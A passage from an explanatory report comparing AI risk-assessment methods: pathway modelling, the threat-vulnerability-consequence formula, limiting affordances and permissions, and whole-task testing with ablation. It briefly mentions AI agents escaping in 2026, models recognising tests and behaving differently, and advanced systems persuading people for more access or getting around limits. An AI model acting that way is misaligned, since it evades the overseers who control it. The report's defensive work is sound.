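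A specialist can draw a pathway as a flowchart without running any tests, but the flowchart contains no probabilities, and Chin doesn't try to supply them. This is a weakness because people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a detailed story will come true.

### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

Both of the methods above begin with the AI system or with one harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops and other meetings with more than 300 people and applies a formula that American security agencies commonly use:

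risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weak points in software, machinery or institutions that let them succeed. Consequence is the resulting damage. The formula therefore combines an AI capability with the state of the world around it, which a list of capabilities leaves out.

AI may increase all three factors at once by helping attackers, making systems harder to understand, and leaving people less time to respond. If each factor rises by 50%, the risk becomes about 3.4 times as large (1.5³). Cutting each factor by a third reduces the risk by about 70%.

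The Federation of American Scientists mainly uses the formula to look for the factor that is easiest to reduce. For instance, vaccination greatly lowered people's vulnerability to polio and reduced its spread, even though the virus still exists. During the Cold War, hotlines between governments made them less vulnerable to misunderstandings. The later New START treaty limited the damage a war could do by capping the number of weapons.

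The report also warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, because attackers adapt and the factors affect one another. An invented example with two hospitals shows how large the error can be. An attack would succeed 90% of the time at the first hospital and 10% of the time at the second, an average of 50%. Criminals know this, so the chance that they attack is 90% for the first and 10% for the second, which also averages 50%. Multiplying the two averages gives a 25% chance of a successful attack per hospital. The correct average is 41%, because the chance is 81% at the first hospital and 1% at the second.

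With AI that acts on its own, the threat and vulnerability factors may merge. Poor oversight is a vulnerability in the company that runs the AI, but it could also turn the AI into a threat.

An analyst would need intelligence about attackers, security audits and estimates of damage to put numbers into the formula, and different organisations usually hold these. The formula also does not show which AI capabilities to examine together. It is more useful for checking that a pathway accounts for the defences as well as the attacker.

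### Taking an ingredient away

Stix and colleagues avoid the search by leaving the mix of capabilities uncertain and limiting the deployment context, affordances and permissions instead. Researchers still disagree about parts of that mix, such as whether an AI system that spreads by itself would strictly need to be able to copy itself. Stix and colleagues leave the question of which combinations are worse than the sum of their parts to future research.

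Suppose there are ten ingredients, some capabilities and some affordances. They can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Removing one ingredient, such as internet access, eliminates 511 of those combinations without anyone having to examine them first. This works only as long as the system can't get the ingredient back.

The review starts with the deployment context. A mistake by an AI system that transcribes old documents in a military archive matters far less than one by a targeting system, although both are in military settings. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and could spread before people have time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

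Next, the reviewers remove the affordances that the job doesn't require and use permissions to narrow the ones that remain. For example, an AI agent may need access to a social media site to read posts, but not permission to publish them. The reviewers repeat the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes.

For the warehouse robot, the review might go like this:

- **Context:** The shelves hold furniture, so a dropped load breaks a chair. If they held solvents, it might start a fire, and the warehouse would need a stricter review.
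- **Affordances:** The robot doesn't need to open the loading doors, because staff can do that. Removing this affordance leaves three aspects and four combinations of two or more, down from eleven.
- **Permissions:** The robot needs to read the stock records but not to edit them, and it should take orders only from the headsets of staff on duty.

These limits block the theft at several points, although nobody has estimated how many strangers would try it. The reviewers needed only a list of what the robot is connected to and what it is allowed to do. The drawback is that night deliveries now have to wait for someone to open the door.

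Limits work best on things a system can do without, so the misheard order is still a problem, because a robot has to hear and move to be useful. Limits also depend on someone imagining what a capable system could do with each affordance, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Stix and colleagues expect the approach to weaken as AI improves, since a more advanced system might persuade people to give it more access or find an unforeseen way around the limits.

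### Testing the whole job

To find out how well a robot understands spoken orders on the job, a warehouse has to run it. Suppose one team tests the robot's speech recognition while it is parked and finds that it understands 98% of orders. Another team types the orders in and finds that the robot reaches the right place 99% of the time. Multiplying the two rates suggests that it will carry out 97% of spoken orders correctly. On a real shift it carries out only 85% correctly, because the noise of its own motor drowns out some of the words. Both teams measured correctly, but neither tested the robot listening while it moved.

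A test of the whole task can reveal this kind of interference. It can also show whether a system notices its mistakes and recovers from them, and whether it combines its skills in an order the testers had not thought of, as OpenAI's models did on the Zero Energy network.

Testers can then find which parts matter by removing them one at a time. A system with ten removable parts has 1,024 possible versions, but this method requires testing only the full system and the ten versions that lack one part. If success falls from 60% to 5% when the system loses its memory, memory is close to essential. However, the method can miss parts that substitute for each other. When a web search and a stored manual supply the same fact, removing only one of them changes nothing, and testers might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

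Measuring how much two parts gain from each other takes four versions. Here are invented success rates for a system with two optional tools:

| | Without tool B | With tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Without tool A | 2% | 8% |
| With tool A | 10% | 40% |

Tool A alone adds 8 percentage points and tool B alone adds 6, for an expected total of 14 if the gains simply add. The actual gain from using both is 38, so 24 points come from the combination. Studies of this kind could measure the size of the synergy, which is mostly missing from the argument about it.

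Whole-task tests also have a serious limit. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a test can establish only a lower bound on what an AI system can do, because the testers may not have found the best way to use it. Testers often can't tell whether they have. Running only a few trials makes this worse, since a system that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%. Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

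Realistic tests are also expensive, because testers have to build a safe copy of the place where the harm would happen. For some harms, they can't run the whole task. No responsible laboratory would make and release a pathogen to find out whether the last step works, so assessors have to test the earlier steps and rely on a pathway for the rest.

### Which methods have changed decisions

Standards that describe a whole task have the strongest record. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, which describes a complete attack, led the company to isolate GPT-6 Astra more strictly and pause some internal work. The British government's test on Zero Energy did not prompt these measures, because its results came out almost three months after the model's release.

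The same episode is also evidence for limits on affordances, since isolating a model takes away some of its opportunities to act. OpenAI's own framework triggered those measures, so Stix and colleagues' version was not the cause. But the episode does show that a company will accept such limits, at least internally, when it is worried enough.

Regulators have adopted pathway modelling, at least in writing. Chin notes that the European Union's code of practice defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Developers who sign the code therefore have a reason to model pathways, but there would be better evidence that the method matters if someone delayed or changed a release because of it.

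The case for the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula is harder to judge. Security agencies have used it for years, but doctors could see the value of polio vaccination without it, and the examples of polio and arms control mostly show that it can describe good decisions after they have been made.

The adapted form of probabilistic risk assessment has produced the fewest results so far. When Wisakanto and colleagues described their spreadsheet, it was an early version that users had only begun to test, and the case studies were still to come. Comments from experts in other high-risk fields had led to changes in the method but not in any AI system. Among other checks, they propose hindcasting, in which assessors apply the method to a past situation and compare the result with what happened. They could start with what OpenAI knew before its agents escaped in 2026, and see whether a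 search through the pairs picks out hacking skill and a way onto the internet. This would require assessors who don't already know the outcome, and they may be hard to find.
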